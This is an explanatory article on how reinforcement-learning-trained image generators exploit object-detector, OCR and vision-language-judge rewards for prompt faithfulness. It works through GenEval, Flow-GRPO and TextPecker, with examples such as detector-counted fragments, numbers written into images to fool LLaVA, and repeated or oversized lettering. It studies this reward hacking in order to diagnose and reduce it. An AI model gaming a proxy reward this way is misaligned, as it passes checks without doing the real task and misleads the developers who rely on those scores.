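# How image generators exploit question-answering, object-detector, OCR and vision-language-judge rewards for prompt faithfulness

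## What is a prompt-faithfulness reward, and when is it exploited?

A prompt-faithfulness reward is an automatic score for how well a generated image matches its text prompt, including whether it has the right objects in the right number, colours and positions, and the right words on a sign. Developers of text-to-image models use these scores in reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, calls reinforcement learning a common last step in training image generators. Most of this work is recent. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count over 200 papers on a single method since mid-2025, though some concern video, speech or 3D models.

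An object detector is a network that draws labelled boxes around the things it recognises. For the prompt "four giraffes beside a sign that says OPEN", a detector reward compares the number of boxes labelled "giraffe" with four, and can use the positions of the boxes to test "beside". An OCR reward uses optical character recognition, software that reads text from images, and measures how much the letters it returns differ from "OPEN". A vision-language judge is a general model that takes images and text together. It can answer questions such as "Are there four giraffes?", or give its probability for "yes" when asked whether the image shows the whole prompt. These question-answering scores are also called VQA (visual question answering) rewards.

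Each check covers only part of the image. Four giraffes beside a sign reading OPNE can get a full score from the detector, and so does a correct sign in an empty field when the OCR reader scores it. The judge can check the most, since a developer can turn every part of the prompt into a question, but a question about the number of giraffes doesn't test whether each one has the right number of legs.

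### How the training works

A diffusion or flow model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. During its original training, developers blend real pictures with noise and train a network to predict how to remove it. In flow matching, now the dominant variant, the blend is xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, where x₀ is a real picture, x₁ is pure noise and t runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict the difference x₁ − x₀ from the blend. To generate an image, the model starts at t = 1 and uses these predictions to step back to t = 0, with the prompt as a further input. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the open model used in many experiments on this subject, takes 40 steps by default.

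That procedure has no step that checks the number of giraffes. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 63% overall on GenEval, a benchmark of short template prompts scored by an object detector, with 50% on counting and 24% on position. Researchers use reinforcement learning to try to reduce these errors.

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) applied reinforcement learning to diffusion models by treating each noise-removal step as an action and giving one reward for the finished image. The generator is the policy, a system that picks images to raise a reward. Flow models needed a further change because their steps are deterministic and the update needs a probability for each step. Flow-GRPO, by Liu and colleagues, adds noise at every step and corrects the step's direction so that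 the overall distribution of images stays the same.

One round of Flow-GRPO then runs as follows. The policy makes 24 images for one prompt, the rollout group, in 10 steps instead of 40 to save time. The reward program scores each finished image. The trainer converts the scores into advantages, which set how strongly each image counts in the update:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of image i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. The update raises the probability of the steps that produced images with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage, with a cap on how much a single update can change the policy. The next round samples images from the updated policy.

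Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If 6 of the 24 images pass, each of them gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one image passes, its advantage is about +4.8. If all of them pass or all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. (Black and colleagues' original model never managed "a dolphin riding a bike", so it could improve on that prompt only through what it learned from others.) The rarer a pass is within its group, the harder the update pushes towards it. This helps when the only pass is the first correct picture of four giraffes, but it does harm when the only pass is a picture that the detector misread, because the formula uses the score without any information about how it was produced.

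Many training runs add a KL penalty, a term that penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a flow model it equals, up to a scaling factor, the squared difference between the predictions of the trained network and a frozen copy of the original at each step. The penalty keeps the policy near a model that already makes decent pictures. But it applies to good changes, such as learning to count, as well as bad ones, and Liu and colleagues report that runs with the penalty take longer to reach the same reward.

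It was once unclear whether the penalty does more than slow things down. Black and colleagues left it out in 2023, citing earlier evidence from language models that it might be equivalent to stopping training early, and picked by hand the last checkpoint before the images deteriorated. Liu and colleagues found that it does more for flow models. With a suitable penalty, the policy reached the same detector score as without one and kept its image quality.

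### Why these rewards spread, and why they remain proxies

Automated rewards are appealing partly because they cost less than human labels. Training on human taste requires people to compare a very large number of images, while a detector can score images at any time without paid labor. Black and colleagues gave this reason for replacing human labels with a reward based on LLaVA, an early vision-language model. LLaVA described each generated image, and the reward was the similarity between its description and the prompt.

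The other attraction is that counts and spellings have right answers. Reinforcement learning had worked well for language models on mathematics, where a program can check the result, and a count of giraffes seems checkable in the same way. Liu and colleagues classify their detector and OCR rewards as "verifiable rewards", separate from "model-based" ones that predict human preference. Their results made the case persuasive, with GenEval rising from 63% to 95% and text accuracy from 59% to 92%.

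The label is too strong, however. The rule compares two numbers exactly, but one of them comes from a trained network that makes mistakes. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version, in which short Python programs score images directly from their pixels. The programs separate the image into regions by colour, classify each region as a circle, square or triangle from its outline, and then compare counts and positions. They need no learned model because the scenes contain only plain coloured shapes. There is no comparable pixel rule for recognising a giraffe, so any check on natural pictures relies on an object detector, a text reader or a vision-language judge. The resulting score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective, which is that the image shows what the prompt asked for. Even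 with exact checks on simple shapes, a policy could earn reward by meeting one easy requirement and ignoring the rest, so Li and colleagues multiply their training reward by a penalty factor to prevent this.

The proxies can pass incorrect images and fail correct ones. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on steering generators towards complex prompts, reports an audit in which GPT-5.5 judged 190 of 227 images that the GenEval scorer had failed (84%) to be correct. GPT-5.5 is itself acting as a vision-language judge here, so the figure measures disagreement between two automated judges, and it covers only one system's rejected images. Even so, wrongful rejections on anything like this scale matter in training, because a correct image with a score of zero gets a negative advantage and the update pushes the policy away from it. *DynEval* (2026), which proposes a rival evaluator, lists other weaknesses in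 existing scorers, including negation and counting.

### False passes and unmeasured losses

A policy can exploit a reward's wrongful acceptances, while wrongful rejections waste training. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy makes performance on the true objective worse. The generator doesn't need to intend this or have any knowledge of the detector or its flaws. It is enough that flawed images sometimes score well and that the update favours whatever scored well. For faithfulness rewards, the definition covers two different problems.

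A false pass is an image that the check accepts although it does not satisfy the prompt. When Black and colleagues trained a policy on prompts that specified a number of animals, it learned to write the number into the picture. One image showed eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA reads text in images, and the lettering led it to accept the count.

Both models in that experiment are long out of date, but newer judges still accept wrong images. Bhatnagar had people label images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from its Flow-GRPO version, then compared the labels with two automatic judges. Of the trained model's images that people called wrong, a judge built on Qwen3-VL-8B passed 18.8% and a detector-based judge passed 9.4%. For images from the original model, the rates were higher, at 34.7% and 13.6%. Another vision-language model had chosen each of those images from 16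 candidates, and the mistakes that remain after such a selection tend to be ones that vision-language models overlook. The figures rest on roughly a hundred wrong images per model, and neither judge served as the training reward. They show that false passes are common enough to find, but evidence of exploitation would also require the share of false passes to grow as the policy trains against the check.

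An unmeasured loss is a decline in something the check does not score, such as realism, detail, style or variety, while the score holds or rises. The image may still fully satisfy the prompt. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward with and without a KL penalty, and both versions reached 0.95. They then measured image quality on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts, using DeQA, a model that rates distortion and damaged texture. The original model's quality score was 4.07, compared with 4.01 for the version trained with the penalty and 2.77 for the version trained without it.

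The two problems call for different evidence. To find false passes, a person has to count the giraffes and read the sign. An image of five flawless giraffes will do well on any quality measure even if the prompt asked for a different number, and a second detector may miss the same errors as the one used in training. Human checks take a lot of work but are fairly dependable, because the questions have definite answers. Two of Bhatnagar's labellers, working separately and without knowing which model had made each image, agreed on 98 of 100 images.

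If an image contains all four giraffes in the prompt, counting them again can't reveal a loss in something the reward doesn't measure. Detecting that loss requires a measure of quality or variety that is independent of the reward, which is harder to get than it seems. When Liu and colleagues trained on a human-preference score without a KL penalty, the images converged on a single style, and different random seeds gave almost the same image. Their quality measures still stayed high, which they thought was probably because those measures overlap with the reward.

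Automatic quality measures also miss some defects. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible structural defects, such as a distorted object. DeQA scored the clean image higher in 51% of the pairs, which is about chance. A steady DeQA score is therefore weak evidence that image quality has held up, but a fall from 4.07 to 2.77 is much stronger evidence that it has dropped.

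### How preference rewards differ

Many experiments compare faithfulness rewards with human-preference rewards, or train on both. The most common human-preference rewards are PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS). Each is a model trained to score images so that the scores predict which of two images people will choose as the better one for the same prompt. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that people prefer image A to image B is 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), where s_A and s_B are the two scores. The scores reflect overall appeal, and faithfulness to the prompt is one of several things that affect it.

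Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a preference model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where users compare images without knowing which generator made them. They found that the model's scores largely failed to reflect whether every requested object was present, because votes seldom depend on a missing item. If a prompt asks for four giraffes, a voter may well prefer an attractive picture of three to a dull one of four. To correct this, they added a checklist reward, in which a judge answers yes/no questions derived from the prompt and the reward is the share answered "yes".

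Preference rewards can also be exploited. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, a large open generator, on their own preference model or on PickScore alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. Hong and colleagues compared preference and detector rewards on Janus-Pro, which generates images piece by piece rather than by removing noise. Training on HPS, a preference reward, gave vivid, over-saturated pictures and lower scores for depicting the requested objects correctly. Training on a detector reward gave simpler scenes centred on the objects, with less variety and realism.

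## How can an image satisfy an object detector and still be wrong?

An object detector produces a list of labelled boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short program computes the reward by comparing that list with the prompt. A wrong image can pass because the list contains a mistake, such as a box around a fourth giraffe that isn't there. It can also pass when the list is accurate, because the program doesn't check every part of the prompt.

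### How GenEval scores an image

*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced a scorer for comparing finished generators, and Liu and colleagues later turned the scorer into a training reward. Its 553 prompts follow fixed patterns, such as a number and an object ("a photo of four giraffes") or two objects and a position. They use 80 everyday object names, ten colours, the numbers two to four, and the positions above, below, left of and right of.

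The scorer first runs Mask2Former, a network that returns a box and a pixel-level outline for each object. It was trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs that also supplies the 80 object names. The scorer keeps every object with a confidence above 0.3, except on counting prompts, where the threshold is 0.9. Ghosh and colleagues raised the threshold because the network tends to return many extra low-confidence boxes when an image contains several objects of one kind. This raised agreement with human annotators on counting from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

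The program then applies a rule for each type of prompt. If the prompt only names objects, the image passes when it has at least one box for each name. An image with three books and two laptops therefore passes for "a photo of a book and a laptop". If the prompt specifies a count, the number of boxes must match it exactly.

For positions, the program compares the centres of the boxes. Object B is to the right of object A if

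x_B > x_A + 0.1 · (w_A + w_B)

where x is the horizontal centre of a box and w its width. The other three directions work the same way. Ghosh and colleagues added the margin because generators often drew objects on top of each other, and people didn't regard such objects as left or right of one another. The margin is small, though. If a bench is 200 pixels wide and a bear 100, their centres need to be only 30 pixels apart, while two boxes of that size standing side by side have centres at least 150 pixels apart. A bench that covers most of the bear can still be "left of" it.

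The program checks colour with a second network, CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a caption. It crops the image to the object's box, paints everything outside the object's outline grey, and compares the crop with captions such as "a photo of a brown giraffe" for each of ten colours. The best match becomes the object's colour. The captions include no option for "mixed" or "none of these", so a giraffe with some green patches can still count as brown. On prompts with two objects in two colours, CLIP's agreement with annotators was 0.01 when it received the whole image and 0.49 when it received the crop with the grey background. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.65.

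An image scores 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. To check these scores, Ghosh and colleagues collected five human annotations for each of 1,200 images. The scorer agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

That is a good result for a test, but it is weaker evidence that the detector would work as a reward. The images came from two generators of the time, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL, and from a web search. Ghosh and colleagues chose the 0.9 bar and the position margin to fit human judgements of these images. They checked by cross-validation that the settings also worked on held-out images, but those came from the same three sources. Training shifts the generator towards images that pass, so a kind of image that the detector wrongly passes may be too rare to affect the 83% and still become common after a few thousand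 updates.

### From a test to a reward

Hard prompts often produce rollout groups in which every image fails, so Liu and colleagues gave partial credit. On counting prompts the reward is

r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

where N_ref is the number in the prompt and N_gen is the number of boxes that the detector returns. On position and colour prompts, the policy earns part of the reward when the object count is right and the rest when the position or colour is right as well. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *STAGE*, used a version of these rules on Janus-Pro, with colour and position credit in proportion to the share of objects that match.

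For "four giraffes", an image of three giraffes gets a reward of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Now suppose one of the three giraffes has an extra head and neck. If the detector draws a fourth box around this fragment with a confidence above 0.9, N_gen is 4 and the reward is 1.0. A fragment detected at 0.91 counts as much as a whole giraffe at 0.99, while a whole giraffe at 0.89 is not counted.

The advantage formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a difference of 0.25 can still produce a large advantage. If 23 of the 24 images in a group show three clean giraffes and the last one has the fragment, the mean reward is 0.76 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The image with the fragment gets an advantage of +4.8 and the clean images get −0.2. A pass/fail reward would give the same values for one pass and 23 failures. Partial credit helps the policy learn when no image has four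 boxes, but in this group it doesn't weaken the push towards the fragment.

A detector limited to COCO's 80 classes can't score a prompt about a squirrel and a nut. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, used Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, which takes object names as text together with the image and searches for whatever the names describe. GPT-4o mini extracted the names from the training prompts in advance. The reward then depends on the kind of prompt:

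- If the prompt contains a spatial relation, the reward is 0.6 times a position score plus 0.4 times the share of named objects that the detector finds.
- If it contains a number, the reward is the share of named objects whose box count equals the requested number.
- For any other prompt, the reward is the share of named objects that the detector finds.

The position score is 1 if the objects lie in the right direction from each other and far enough apart, and 0 if the direction is wrong. An image with both objects on the wrong sides therefore still scores 0.4 overall. If the direction is right but the objects are too close, the position score is the overlap of the two boxes divided by their combined area. If the code follows this description, a bird partly merged with the scissors below it would score higher than a bird just above them.

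The formula also uses only one branch per prompt. As written, it scores "three giraffes to the left of a sign" with the spatial branch and doesn't check that there are three. No branch covers colour, so a green dog and a purple cat earn full reward for "a red dog and a yellow cat". When Jiang and colleagues trained on this reward alone, the colour score on a separate benchmark, T2I-CompBench, still rose from 0.64 to 0.74. They attributed this to the requested objects appearing more often, since an object has to be present to have the right colour. With a VQA reward based on questions about each object and its colour, the score reached 0.82. Their final model averaged the detector reward with a VQA score and a human-preference score, partly to keep the policy from exploiting any single reward.

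The rules give the following scores for "a photo of four giraffes":

| Image | GenEval test | Grounding DINO reward | Flow-GRPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four giraffes, four boxes | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Three giraffes, three boxes | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Three giraffes and a fragment, four boxes | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Four giraffes, two of them inside one box | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Four giraffes and a fragment, five boxes | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

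Under all three rules, the picture with the fragment beats a correct picture in which two animals overlap.

### What the boxes leave out

Ghosh and colleagues name the detector's vocabulary as a main limitation. COCO has a class for people but none for fingers, so the scorer can check that an image contains three people but not that each hand has five fingers. Nor can it check that a giraffe has four legs. Ghosh and colleagues expected open-vocabulary detectors, which can in principle look for fingers, to ease this limitation. But Jiang and colleagues' program searches only for objects that the prompt names, and few prompts name fingers.

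Hong and colleagues tested how much Grounding DINO's score depends on the shape of an object. They used it to score the same 202 pairs of clean and defective images that had exposed DeQA's weakness. The two images scored the same in 143 pairs, the clean image scored higher in 46, and the defective image scored higher in 13. For example, both images for the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors" got the full score of 1.0.

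These numbers suggest that defects usually don't change the detector's score. When the score did change, the clean image scored higher more than three times as often as the flawed one, so the reward doesn't generally encourage distorted objects. But images with the same score in the same rollout group get the same advantage, so if training distorts objects for some other reason, the detector reward will seldom correct this. Most of these cases are losses of quality that the detector doesn't measure rather than false passes, because a misshapen bird above misshapen scissors still shows what the prompt asked for.

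### Correct images that fail

Ghosh and colleagues describe three ways their scorer goes wrong. When objects of the same kind overlap, the detector may put one box around several of them. When an object has holes, as a chair back does, the outline may include the background behind the holes, and CLIP then judges the wrong colour. The detector also generalises poorly from photographs to clip art and other simple drawings. More recently, *DynEval* reports the same weakness for artistic styles and for any look that is rare in the detector's training data.

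In the original study, the scorer seems to have wrongly rejected images more often than it wrongly passed them. People accepted 57% of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, while the scorer's average for that model was 50%. The figures were 72% and 61% for IF-XL, and 42% and 35% for the web images. The comparison is rough because annotators rated images for only 100 of the prompts.

A strict scorer's wrongful rejections push the policy away from correct images, and the push is largest late in training. Once 95% of images pass, a group of 24 typically contains about one failure. With exactly one, the failed image gets an advantage of −4.8, while each of the 23 passes gets only +0.2. If the failed image correctly shows four giraffes but was rejected because two overlap, the largest push in the group is against a correct image.

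The share of such cases should also grow as the policy improves, because real mistakes become rarer while the detector's trouble with overlapping animals stays the same, at least until the policy stops drawing them. The high rate of overturned rejections in the *EPIC* audit is consistent with this, but the audit can't show that the share grows because its images didn't come from a policy in training.

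### Which images are safest

A detector reward can narrow the range of images a policy produces even if the detector never passes a wrong image. Suppose every image in a group correctly shows four giraffes. In half of them the animals are well apart, and the detector passes these 95% of the time. In the other half they overlap, and the detector passes these 70% of the time. Under a pass/fail reward, the average advantage is about +0.33 for the spaced-out images and −0.33 for the overlapping ones. Training therefore pushes the policy towards spacing the giraffes out, although the prompt doesn't specify spacing.

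The same reasoning applies to each step of the scorer. The 0.9 bar favours animals that are large, whole and easy to recognise, with no distant herd that might add a fifth box. The risk of merged boxes favours gaps between them. The position rule favours objects that stand far apart along the axis in the prompt. Colour classification favours solid shapes in a single strong colour under plain light, because a shadow or a sunset can shift CLIP's best match. The detector's photographic training data favours a photographic look over a painted one. (GenEval's own prompts all begin with "a photo of", so a rejected drawing is arguably a correct rejection there. It becomes a problem if the policy carries the habit over to a request for a watercolour.)

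All of this is inferred from the rules, and researchers' observations are less specific. Hong and colleagues looked through images from Janus-Pro after training on Grounding DINO alone and found the simpler, object-centred scenes already mentioned. Training on a human-preference reward with the same prompts gave a different look, so the prompts can't be the whole explanation, and the detector reward is a likely cause of the simplification. Larger objects, wider gaps and flatter lighting would all be consistent with it, but confirming them would require measuring the boxes before and after training.

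### Duplicates, blends and broken bicycles

Hong and colleagues also give the clearest examples of malformed objects under a detector reward. After training with this reward, Janus-Pro drew duplicated limbs, objects with overlapping outlines, and blends such as a human body with a bear's head. For the prompt "a photo of a cow", it often produced duplicated or distorted animals.

If the prompt asks for a person and a bear, a single creature made from both can pass falsely, because the detector may draw a box for each name. The third branch of Jiang and colleagues' rules only tests whether the detector finds a cow, so it doesn't penalize a second one. This explains why duplicates remain after training.

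It is less clear that the reward causes these defects. Hong and colleagues found the same kinds of defects under every reward they tried, including the human-preference score, which doesn't use boxes. They also tracked a separate artifact score during training, and none of the existing rewards meaningfully improved it. This is good evidence that training with a detector reward fails to remove defects, but showing that it adds them would also require counting defects in the original model's images.

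When Ma and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on GenEval's rules, the model gradually lost the ability to draw a structurally sound bicycle in some runs, while its evaluation score levelled off. This happened mainly in long runs, with a high learning rate or a weak KL penalty.

They attribute this mainly to the nearly identical backgrounds that images for the same prompt often share, rather than to what the detector prefers. If one image passes and another fails, the update raises the probability of the shared patches in the first and lowers it in the second. These conflicting updates add noise, which slowly damages what the model had learned before. The detector's coarse scores also contribute. Visibly different images often get the same reward, so the policy gets no signal about which is better. Ma and colleagues found that training fluctuated more with GenEval's rules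 than with rewards that vary smoothly.

Training the smaller, 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro with the same settings lowered its GenEval score from 0.64 to 0.57. Exploitation would have raised the score, so the damage came from unstable training. Broken objects after detector training therefore establish exploitation only if the detector also accepts them.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even with a KL penalty, some prompts still led to occasional reward hacking. Measuring how often this happens would require people to check images that pass the training detector at several points during a run. Bhatnagar's labels come closest to this. His detector-based judge passed a smaller share of wrong images after Flow-GRPO training than before it, so the labels don't show an increase in reward hacking. But a fragment that passes the training detector may not pass his judge.

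## How do text-rendering rewards get satisfied by bad lettering?

An OCR reward works like a detector reward, except that the network returns a string of characters instead of a list of boxes. The usual score is

r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

where N_ref is the length of the requested text and N_e is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TextPecker*, describe a score of this form as the usual choice in earlier work, including Flow-GRPO.

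Suppose the prompt is for a sign with the word "OPEN". If the OCR model returns "OPEM", one substitution corrects it and the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. "OPNE" needs two edits and gets 0.5, although a person would probably call it a single slip. Because the formula divides the number of edits by the length of the text, one wrong letter in a 40-character slogan lowers the reward by only 0.025.

The program sees nothing except the string, so an image can get full marks with lettering that nobody would want on a sign.

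### Extra text at no cost

Some versions of the reward also ignore extra text. *Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (Xie, Ye and Chen, 2026) uses a program that removes spaces, converts the requested text and the reader's output to lower case, and gives full marks if the requested text appears anywhere in the output. The program uses edit distance only if the text doesn't appear. Ignoring extra text prevents a correct sign in a street scene from losing marks for legitimate text around it, which can include shop names and number plates.

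But the program ignores mistaken extra lettering as well as legitimate extra text, such as a number plate. A sign that reads "OPEN OPEN OPEN" gets 1.0 under this rule, whereas the plain formula would require eight deletions and give 0. "NOT OPEN" and "REOPENING SOON" also get 1.0.

Extra copies can raise the expected reward because only one has to be correct. If a policy spells the word correctly 60% of the time and the copies are independent, an image with one copy gets the full reward 60% of the time, and an image with three copies gets it 94% of the time. Real copies in one image are unlikely to be fully independent, so the advantage would be smaller, but extra copies would still help.

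In an early experiment with a different OCR reward, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to redraw film-poster lettering in another language, one character per image (*Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages*). For a prompt such as "a typography of 'K'", the reward was the probability that an OCR model assigned to K. The generator learned to fill the image with many small copies of the letter.

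Choi and colleagues don't explain why small copies scored well, but the reason may be character size. They shrank the generated images to 25 by 25 pixels before testing them, because OCR models couldn't interpret larger characters. If the model used for the reward had the same limitation, one large K would have scored worse than several small ones.

To discourage extra copies, Choi and colleagues multiplied the reward by e^−(n−1), where n is the number of characters the OCR model detects. Two copies then keep 37% of the reward and three keep 14%. With this penalty, the reinforcement-learning stage raised accuracy on English letters from 0.45 to 0.72, as measured by an OCR model not used in training. The penalty suits images that should contain exactly one character, but it doesn't penalize copies that the training OCR model misses. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, and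 Choi and colleagues don't report how often the exploit occurred.

### When the text takes over the picture

A policy can also enlarge the requested text until it crowds out the scene. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a text-rendering reward. They did not use a KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues had found to protect image quality. After 480 steps, text accuracy had risen from 0.58 to 0.94. Sample images from different stages of training show the lettering covering more and more of the picture until the scene collapses.

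Wang and colleagues do not report measurements of the text area, so the evidence for this growth is visual. The model's GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52. An average of three image-quality and human-preference scores, scaled so that the original model scored 1.00, fell to 0.88. The damage was milder when they trained FLUX.1-dev, another open generator, with a related method called DanceGRPO. Text accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.90, the quality average fell to 0.96, and the GenEval score stayed at 0.63.

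Text might grow because large letters are probably easier to draw cleanly and to read, and the reward formula has no penalty for the space they occupy. Suppose a prompt asks for a bakery with a small "OPEN" sign. Half of the images in the rollout group show the bakery with one letter wrong, and the other half show the word spelled correctly across the whole image. The rewards are 0.75 and 1.0, so each bakery image gets an advantage of −1 and each text-filled image gets +1.

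Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training method. Flow-GRPO caps each update by comparing the probability of a noise-removal step under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that made the image. If the ratio of the two leaves a narrow band around 1 in the direction of the update, that step adds no further push. For flow models, the average logarithm of this ratio is

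−‖Δμ‖² / (2σ²dt)

where Δμ is the change in the predicted next image and σ²dt is the variance of the added noise. This value is negative whenever the policy has changed, so the ratios sit too low. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, none of them crossed the upper edge of the band. The cap therefore never held back the push towards high-scoring images, although it did limit the push away from low-scoring ones.

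Wang and colleagues corrected the offset and evened out the size of the updates across the noise-removal steps. With the same reward and number of training steps, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached a text accuracy of 0.93, a GenEval score of 0.65 and a quality average of 0.99. A policy can therefore earn almost the entire OCR reward without degrading the rest of the image. Human evaluators comparing 100 pairs of images also clearly preferred the corrected version for image quality. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction can't remove exploitation caused by the limits of the reward itself.

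Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, give a more direct example of how models with the same OCR accuracy can produce images of different quality. They trained one version of Stable Diffusion 3 using Flow-GRPO with the OCR reward alone, and another with an added reward for similarity to reference images, measured with CLIP. Both versions raised OCR accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91. Twelve expert evaluators compared the results in pairs on 100 prompts, and the version with the added reward won 85.3% of the comparisons on aesthetics.

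This comparison doesn't isolate the damage done by the OCR reward, because the winning policy also had reference images from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, to imitate. But the evaluators also rated the OCR-only policy below the original Stable Diffusion 3 on aesthetics and quality. Mao and colleagues tried adding a KL penalty to the OCR-only run, but it didn't solve the problem. Accuracy reached only 0.80, and they found the result sensitive to the strength of the penalty.

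### Readers that correct the mistakes

In all these cases, the reader may have read the letters correctly. A different problem arises when it returns the right word for badly drawn letters.

Developers train OCR models to recover the intended text from worn signs, blurred receipts and partly hidden labels, so a good model ignores a smudge or a missing stroke. A text-rendering reward needs to penalise those flaws instead. If the generator draws the E in "OPEN" with four horizontal bars, an OCR model that treats the extra bar as noise returns "OPEN", and the image gets a reward of 1.0.

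Zhu and colleagues describe two ways in which text-recognition models hide defects from the reward. The models often correct damaged characters to form likely words, and they often skip regions that they can't read with confidence. Skipping a region lowers the reward if the region contains the requested text. But if the prompt asks for "OPEN" and the image shows a clean "OPEN" above three lines of meaningless squiggles, a model that skips the squiggles returns exactly the requested string.

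A model that knows more about language can be worse at checking lettering. Xie and colleagues show one malformed Chinese character that two models handled differently. A specialist OCR model relied on the shape and returned a similar-looking wrong character, which earned no credit. A general vision-language model inferred the intended character from the surrounding text and gave full credit. This is a single example, but it shows how replacing an OCR model with a more capable general model could increase false passes.

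Zhu and colleagues tested the weakness on a larger scale. They asked models to mark the malformed characters in images of generated text, and counted an answer as correct if the number of marked characters was between 0.7 and about 1.43 times the true number. The table gives the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. The last column shows how much of the well-formed English text each model read correctly.

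| Model | Malformed characters, English (F1) | Malformed characters, Chinese (F1) | Well-formed English text (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.415 |
| GPT-5 | 0.170 | 0.226 | 0.556 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.183 | 0.153 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.807 |
| TextPecker, built on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.862 | 0.925 | 0.918 |

PP-OCRv5 scores near zero partly because an ordinary OCR model isn't designed to report malformed characters. The general models' scores are more informative because those models were told to report such defects. Of the untrained models, Qwen3-VL-8B was the best at reading English and almost the worst at noticing defects. TextPecker is the same network after further training on examples with marked defects, so the network can learn to notice them, though its original training did little to encourage this.

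TextPecker's own scores are probably somewhat inflated, because most of its test images resemble its training data. On images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which supplied none of the training images, a TextPecker model scored 0.752 on ordinary lettering and 0.571 on extremely stylised lettering, where decorative letters are hard to tell from broken ones. The comparison includes GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, but not their successors.

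OCR models that read malformed letters as correct seem to do less harm in training than the table might suggest. When Zhu and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with an ordinary OCR reward, the average share of well-formed characters rose from 67.2% to 97.6%, according to TextPecker. A badly broken letter often causes a misreading, so the reward still pushes the policy towards cleaner shapes. The remaining errors are the ones the OCR model still reads as correct. In Zhu and colleagues' examples, these appear mostly in small, dense text, where lines come out wavy or blurred. This is good evidence that an OCR reward leaves some defects uncorrected, but not that training makes malformed letters more common.

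### Scoring the shape of letters

Zhu and colleagues turned their detector into a reward with two equally weighted parts. The structural part is

S_Q = 1 − 5 · N_a / N_P, limited to the range from 0 to 1

where N_P is the number of characters in the image and N_a is the number marked as malformed. The factor of 5 makes rare defects costly. One malformed letter in a 20-character sign reduces this part to 0.75, and one in a four-letter sign reduces it to 0.

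The other part compares the text word by word. The program pairs the words in the image with the requested words to minimize the total edit distance, adds 1 for every unpaired word, and divides by the larger of the two word counts. The score is 1 minus the result. Extra words now lower the score, and a malformed letter also counts as a spelling error because the detector replaces it with a marker.

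For a sign that should say "OPEN", the formulas give these rewards:

| Lettering in the image | Edit distance only | With the rule for extra text | TextPecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OPNE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| NOT OPEN | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| OPEN OPEN OPEN | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| OPEN with a malformed E that the OCR reader accepts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

Of the three, only TextPecker gives the malformed sign less than full marks, and only if it detects the defect. It also penalizes a clean misspelling less than the plain formula does, because half of its reward is for well-formed letters, regardless of what they spell.

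In theory, a policy can exploit this combination by adding clean text, because the structural part depends on the share of malformed characters, though nobody has reported a policy doing so. If the sign with the malformed E also contains four extra four-letter words, the structural part rises from 0 to 0.75 and the word part falls from 0.75 to 0.15, which raises the total from 0.38 to 0.45. A clean "OPEN" still scores much higher, so the loophole would matter only while the policy cannot yet reliably draw the word.

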